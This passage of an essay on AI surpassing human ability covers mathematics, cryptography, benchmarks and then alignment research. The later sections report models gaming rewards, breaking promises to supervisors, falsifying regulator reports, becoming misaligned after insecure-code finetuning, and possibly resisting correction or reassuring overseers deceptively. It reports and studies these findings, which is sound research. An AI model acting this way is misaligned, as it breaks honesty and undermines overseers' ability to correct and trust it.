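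One person may also have come close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages on the same day, after almost 12 years of work. His former thesis adviser found its completely different approach credible. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that people using AI have since found possible problems in the draft. If Masullo can repair it, he will have shown that one person could find a proof, though Alpöge and Claude would still have been far faster.

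### Exotic spheres, fluids and curves

On December 4, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also forbids creases and corners. An exotic sphere is the same as an ordinary sphere only by the looser standard. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts the earlier work. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that every candidate in four dimensions is a true sphere by the looser standard, and Simon Donaldson's work led to exotic versions of ordinary four-dimensional space. But nobody knew whether the four-dimensional sphere had an exotic version.

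In the main paper, the model constructs infinitely many exotic spheres. To show that they differ from the ordinary sphere, it uses Khovanov homology, a calculation Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. Smoothly equivalent spaces must give the same answer, but the exotic spheres give a different answer from the ordinary one, as 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) explains. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that OpenAI released six papers totalling about 465 pages, along with a Lean proof that takes a different route. The Lean proof establishes that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, but leaves out some further results, including the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

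OpenAI presented the papers as the model's own work, so people seem to have steered it less than Alpöge steered Claude. But the model relied heavily on human mathematics. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford said he was excited by the proof, and that it contains new ideas and builds partly on his own work. Alpöge had got similar results at Anthropic but decided not to publish them.

In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of moving fluids. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on it for a year. Amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve one of a group of problems, OpenAI directed a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing at the group, and announced its solution a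 week later. People therefore still chose which problems the model worked on. A bitter dispute over credit followed, and on November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

The race to find elliptic curves of high rank shows a more modest kind of superiority. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2

The elliptic curve y² = x³ − 2 has a solution at x = 3 and y = 5. The line that touches the curve there meets it again at x = 129/100, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions, and this curve has a rank of 1. In 2024, Noam Elkies, a Harvard mathematician, and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve with a rank of at least 29. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine,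 November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32 between August and November. These searches went beyond anything people had found, but they used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

### Cryptography, software and biology

Cryptographers test a new method by publishing it and inviting experts to break it. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of such review, though no one had deployed it. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it from 128 to 64, for example, reduces an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Anthropic reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that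 the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The HAWK result is strong evidence that AI can beat people on problems that haven't been neglected, because experts had been trying to break HAWK and had a clear reason to. But two years of review by a small field is much less effort than mathematicians have spent on the Riemann hypothesis. We also can't tell from the result alone how much the researcher contributed and how much the model did.

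In software, the evaluation organisation METR uses task length to compare models with people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. METR's method, introduced in 2025, fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 90% of three-hour tasks and 9% of 270-hour ones. These hours measure the difficulty of a task for people, not how long the model works.

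METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. A 27-hour horizon does not make a model superhuman, because skilled people could do the tasks too. METR's direct comparison with skilled people is more informative, and it found that models usually match or beat them on its coding and optimisation tasks. Those people are a better comparison than the general public, but they are not necessarily the world's best programmers.

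The measure is also starting to require too much human time. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would reach 270 hours in a year. Timing five people on each of 20 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. The measure also can't cover tasks that a model completes but people fail, because those tasks have no human completion time.

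The weakest of these cases is from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, about as many as one person works in ten years. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, responded that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

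*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If Mestre is right, the agents were not the first to find the system, even if they found it independently. In early October, nobody knew what the system does, and finding out would take experiments, not just a database search.

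### Puzzles, explanations and physical work

For much of 2026, the best-known task that ordinary people did better than AI systems was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Chollet (2026) designed the games to need no language or outside knowledge. When he introduced them in March, people could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. That gap has since almost closed. The newest scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

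| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best AI systems | Below 1% | Not stated |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not stated |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not stated |

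In the standard set-up, a model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The other set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up. The set-up that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players can remember their thoughts between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with its memory system, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But that baseline is the median number of actions among members of the public who completed a level, so the result shows only that Astra outperforms a typical person, not the best one. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person as the baseline, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that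 this gave luck too much influence.

Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 had a much smaller lead over the previous model. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

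Good mathematicians are still better than Claude at explaining a proof. Alpöge called Claude's ordinary-language account of the Riemann proof an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'" and did not release it. Newspapers reported that the account ran to 250,000 pages, though IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says he later apologised for a joke about that number. Mathematicians need an explanation because they want to know why a statement is true, not just that it is. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, says "we just don't know what the proof is".

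AI's record on physical tasks is more uneven. In 2023, a drone trained by reinforcement learning won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Housework is harder to turn into a contest with a clear winner. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the winning entry scored 26% on 50 household tasks performed by simulated robots, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. People controlling the same robots remotely had supplied 10,000 successful demonstrations. That result is a year old, and the history of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gap may have narrowed since.

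### Which definitions the record meets

AI systems are now superhuman at some intellectual work under any reasonable definition. Chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins already qualified, and there is now a strong case for adding proving mathematical statements that people have already formulated. The Poincaré result is better evidence for this than the Riemann proof because people seem to have contributed less to it. The Levels of AGI grid would classify all of these as superhuman narrow AI.

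The evidence does not show that any AI system is superintelligent, in the sense of clearly outperforming the best individual in each of nearly all cognitive fields. Most of it comes from work that someone can check, and much of it from one subject. Understanding AI suggests that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes general wisdom and social skills, which none of these results test. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass everyone at all intellectual activities, so one shortfall, such as Claude's attempt to explain its proof, is enough to fail it.

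Arbital's standard is demanding even within mathematics, because a system fails it if a person can think of a better plan than the system's own. Alpöge evidently improved Claude's plan by choosing the analogy, so Claude does not meet the standard. Alpöge's contribution also counts against classing Claude as AI++, Chalmers's term for a system as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse, since a mouse could not give a mathematician that kind of help.

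The case for a collective superintelligence is stronger than these verdicts suggest, since 950 agents can search databases faster than any team of people. But Bostrom required such a group to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains, and a disputed discovery in one domain is far from that. Astra used so few actions that it looks superhuman by Chollet's measure, at least compared with a typical player. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game. Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra had far more of that than any player.

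### Training and checking behind the results

We can't tell from these achievements how far a model would get on human data alone. The model behind OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs predicted text better than its predecessors, but it also went through the later training stages. OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and there is no public breakdown of what each stage of its training contributed. All these systems fit at least reading C, in which a model learns from trial and error as well as from text and human feedback.

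Feedback probably also mattered while the models were working. Even if each line of Claude's Riemann proof had only a one-in-a-million chance of an error that would invalidate it, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right without a check would be e⁻¹⁷, or about one in 24 million. A proof this long almost certainly depended on running the checker and fixing mistakes along the way. Even a pure base model that used Lean's responses to correct itself would be learning something from outside the human record.

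But the proofs could hardly have existed without human mathematics. The Poincaré papers use Khovanov's calculation and Manolescu's work, and the Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's argument. An agent starting from nothing would have had to reinvent those tools or find substitutes.

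## Does the source of learning matter for safety?

The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 learned from human text and then by trial and error, guided by rewards. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, care which of these a model's abilities come from. Many think that imitating people is safer than learning by trial and error. If they are right and the ceiling claim is true, abilities that go beyond people's would have to come from the riskier source.

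### Why imitation might be safer

A model that learned from human writing has picked up human concepts along with facts. If someone asks it to clear a desk, it can tell that the owner doesn't want the laptop thrown away, even though nobody mentioned it. A robot trained only with rewards for bare desk surface would have no reason to keep the laptop.

Such a model also reasons in words that people can read. Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, so a system that learned to think from experience might stop using it.

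There is also a mathematical argument for staying close to what people do. Suppose that no action is more than *c* times as likely from the model as from people. Then

expected harm from the model ≤ c × expected harm from people

because each harmful action adds at most *c* times as much to the total. Jessica Taylor used this result in 2016 to argue for systems that choose from the better part of a familiar range of actions instead of searching for the single best one.

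For a perfect imitator, *c* is 1. If people do something disastrous in one decision out of a billion, so does the imitator. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty allows a much larger *c*, and without the penalty *c* has no limit. With a penalty constant of 0.1, as in the earlier example, training can make an action up to about 22,000 times as likely. If the disastrous action earned full reward, it could then happen in about one decision out of 45,000.

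### How imitation can go wrong

Any safety guarantee that comes from learning from human data is only as good as the people in the data. The web contains fraudulent emails, propaganda and many confidently stated errors, and a good predictor has to predict all of them. Scale also matters, because a person will probably never make a mistake that happens once in a billion decisions, but a model that makes a billion decisions a day will make it about once a day.

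A strong predictor also need not share the aims of the people it predicts. Yudkowsky's actress can play a murderer without being one, and a model could likewise write like a conscientious doctor without caring about patients. The difference hardly matters unless something moves the model into a different role.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious advice or said things like AIs should enslave humans in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a class. The training used no rewards, so imitating a narrow set of harmful examples was enough to cause this behavior.

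The safety argument is about whether training makes a system match examples or seek high scores, not whether its data comes from humans. Ratings are human data, but they reward a model for whatever people approve of, and training for approval has led people to accept more wrong answers. AlphaFold learned mostly from records of nature, but it only had to match measured protein shapes, so it was not rewarded for approval.

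### What rewards can teach by accident

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well, including behavior no person would choose. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players did on average. An agent trained to imitate human players would have finished the race.

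A model can also learn the wrong lesson and still behave correctly in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The paper focuses on a more general lesson, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward, and does that. While the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions, so training can't distinguish the two. Their behaviour differs when the grader is wrong or absent.

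Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why training might produce this tendency. Getting a high score is a simple goal, and a model that has it doesn't need to work out why it should try to score well.

### Does the model follow its grader?

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks to see whose preference each followed.

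The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and answer accordingly. The documents also have to describe a conflict, because in early trials models that learned only one party's preferences often inferred that everyone else shared them.

The measure is

gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers the behaviour) − logit(rate if the other party does)

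where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party every time. On three harder sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader.

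They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at four points in a reinforcement learning run for ability only, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two.

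The most striking result is about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then cannot finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
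| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents, so telling it that the grader wanted the job finished changed little. It became mostly honest when told that the grader wanted honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave similar results.

Models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader's preferences more. When choosing between two ways of building a list in Python, the OpenAI model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rose from 2 to 15.

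OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the effect may not occur in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its training with verifiers, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one family of models. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to appear, or something in o3's training may have encouraged it.

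### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A tendency can spread even if no one rewards it. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and reasons about the grader in 40% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. It then reasons about the grader in 16% of all attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% and leaves the other two rates unchanged, that share rises to 37%.

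*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average value. In a toy experiment with GRPO, traits correlated with success became more common and those correlated with failure became rarer, even though the reward did not depend on these traits. A trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not spread.

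In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They want to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at any exercise either through a habit that works only on that exercise or by guessing what the grader will reward. Each habit starts with 1,000 times the weight of grader-guessing, and each successful use of a strategy raises its weight by 1%. If training consists of a single exercise that reinforces both strategies 1,000 times, their weights grow by the same factor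 and the habit keeps its lead. If the same training is spread over 100 exercises, each habit is reinforced only 10 times and gains about 10%. Grader-guessing is still reinforced 1,000 times, which multiplies its weight by about 21,000 and leaves it with about 19 times the weight of any one habit.

The essay's own model gave a similar result, in which enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start. Both results depend on practice in one environment carrying over to others. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning are also useful almost everywhere, so variety strengthens them too. Developers want varied training for this reason, and narrowing it to avoid the pressure toward reward-seeking would mean giving up some of the ability they want.

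Developers can also intervene before reinforcement learning, by changing what a model learns from people. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how heavy reinforcement learning can make already common tendencies even more common, so what a model learned from people affects how reinforcement learning changes it. Kaplan's figures from Anthropic fit this idea but don't prove it. IT之家 reports that an automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models got larger. But Kaplan warns that larger models also recognise tests more often, and they may behave better because of it. Kaplan also warns that badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can directly teach models to chase scores.

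### Silver and Sutton's answer

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, so they require a high degree of trust. But Silver and Sutton outline a way to steer such agents.

Rewards would come from measured consequences. A health assistant might earn rewards for lowering its user's resting heart rate and improving their sleep, and a language tutor for its pupil's exam results. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's request, so "improve my fitness" might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The network would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user said they were. If a runner hit every target but felt exhausted, it could give more weight to sleep. The agent would learn mostly from the measurements,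 and the network would use a small amount of human feedback to determine which of them mattered.

Silver and Sutton expect three safety benefits from agents that learn from experience. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and can notice that its behaviour is distressing people and stop. Second, people can correct a bad reward step by step. In the well-known example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern would change the AI's reward long before then. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. Third, physical experience takes time. A new drug needs real trials however clever its designer is, and this delay may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

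Having to act in the real world slows learning where nobody has a good simulator. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's website, argues that reinforcement learning needs tasks that thousands of copies can attempt in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each repair their own copy of some software, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon without Amazon blocking them. Companies partly get round this by building replicas of popular websites. The slowdown is smallest in mathematics, programming and much AI research, which already happen on computers. Slow consequences also delay the discovery that a reward was wrong. If a treatment's harm appears only after ten years, the health assistant will have been rewarded for recommending it throughout that time.

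### Byrnes's criticism

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

One of Byrnes's concerns is specification gaming, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a health assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate could get the user to take beta blockers. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal from it, as in the coin example. User feedback helps with both as long as people notice the problem and can still change the agent. Developers have always debugged agents by watching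 one misbehave, switching it off, fixing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this method to fail with an agent that understands the procedure and would benefit from preventing it. Such an agent might also find it easier to reassure a worried user than to remove the cause of the worry.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that these failures will become common again because developers will write the rewards of future agents in code, whereas people can tell today's models what they want in ordinary language. That objection is weaker against Silver and Sutton's design, because a network trained on human text could interpret the user's request. But in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a language model trained too hard against such a network exploited the network's errors. Constant feedback would correct some of those errors, but it is unclear whether it could do so faster than a very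 capable agent found new ones.

A reader who replied to Byrnes's essay is more hopeful, suggesting that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway before they can reach extreme abilities. The reader cites the behaviour of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that cheats on tests is a poor programmer, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. But that reason covers only cheating that customers eventually notice, and the reader does not address goals that a system learns by mistake. Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing a reward-seeker for bad behaviour may only teach it more about what the grader checks.

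In Shapira's March 2026 interview, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Byrnes still expected the next kind of AI to be less friendly than today's language models.

### Judging strategies that nobody has demonstrated

If going beyond people requires experience, the mathematical guarantee for imitation stops helping once a system goes beyond them. An action that people never take has a human probability of zero, so the guarantee cannot cover it for any value of *c*. Evaluators would have to judge such an action on its merits, without any example of a competent person taking it.

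AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which commentators misjudged, is a mild example of the difficulty. The game revealed the move's value within hours, and a wrong verdict would have harmed no one. A new way to run a hospital or a power grid might take years to evaluate and might do irreversible harm. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues more generally that current alignment methods rely on human supervision, which people cannot reliably provide once models are superhuman.

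Even good evaluators may not be enough to keep a system safe, because training can amplify their mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar strategies are harmful, and that evaluators catch 90% of those and wrongly reject 10% of the rest. They accept 855 sound strategies and 5 harmful ones, so fewer than 1% of the accepted strategies are harmful. But if the harmful ones score slightly higher, perhaps because the harm appears only later, further reinforcement learning will make them steadily more common, whereas a model trained to imitate the accepted strategies would keep producing them at the same low rate.

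How dangerous this becomes depends on how capable the system is. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research considers reward-seekers and similar systems easier to defend against, early on, than AIs that scheme towards a long-term goal. A system that seeks only a high score on its current task shares no goal with its other copies, and developers may be able to satisfy it with few resources. But Redwood Research thinks that if such systems become far superhuman, they will pose an enormous risk of people losing control, and that developers will eventually have to learn to avoid creating them.
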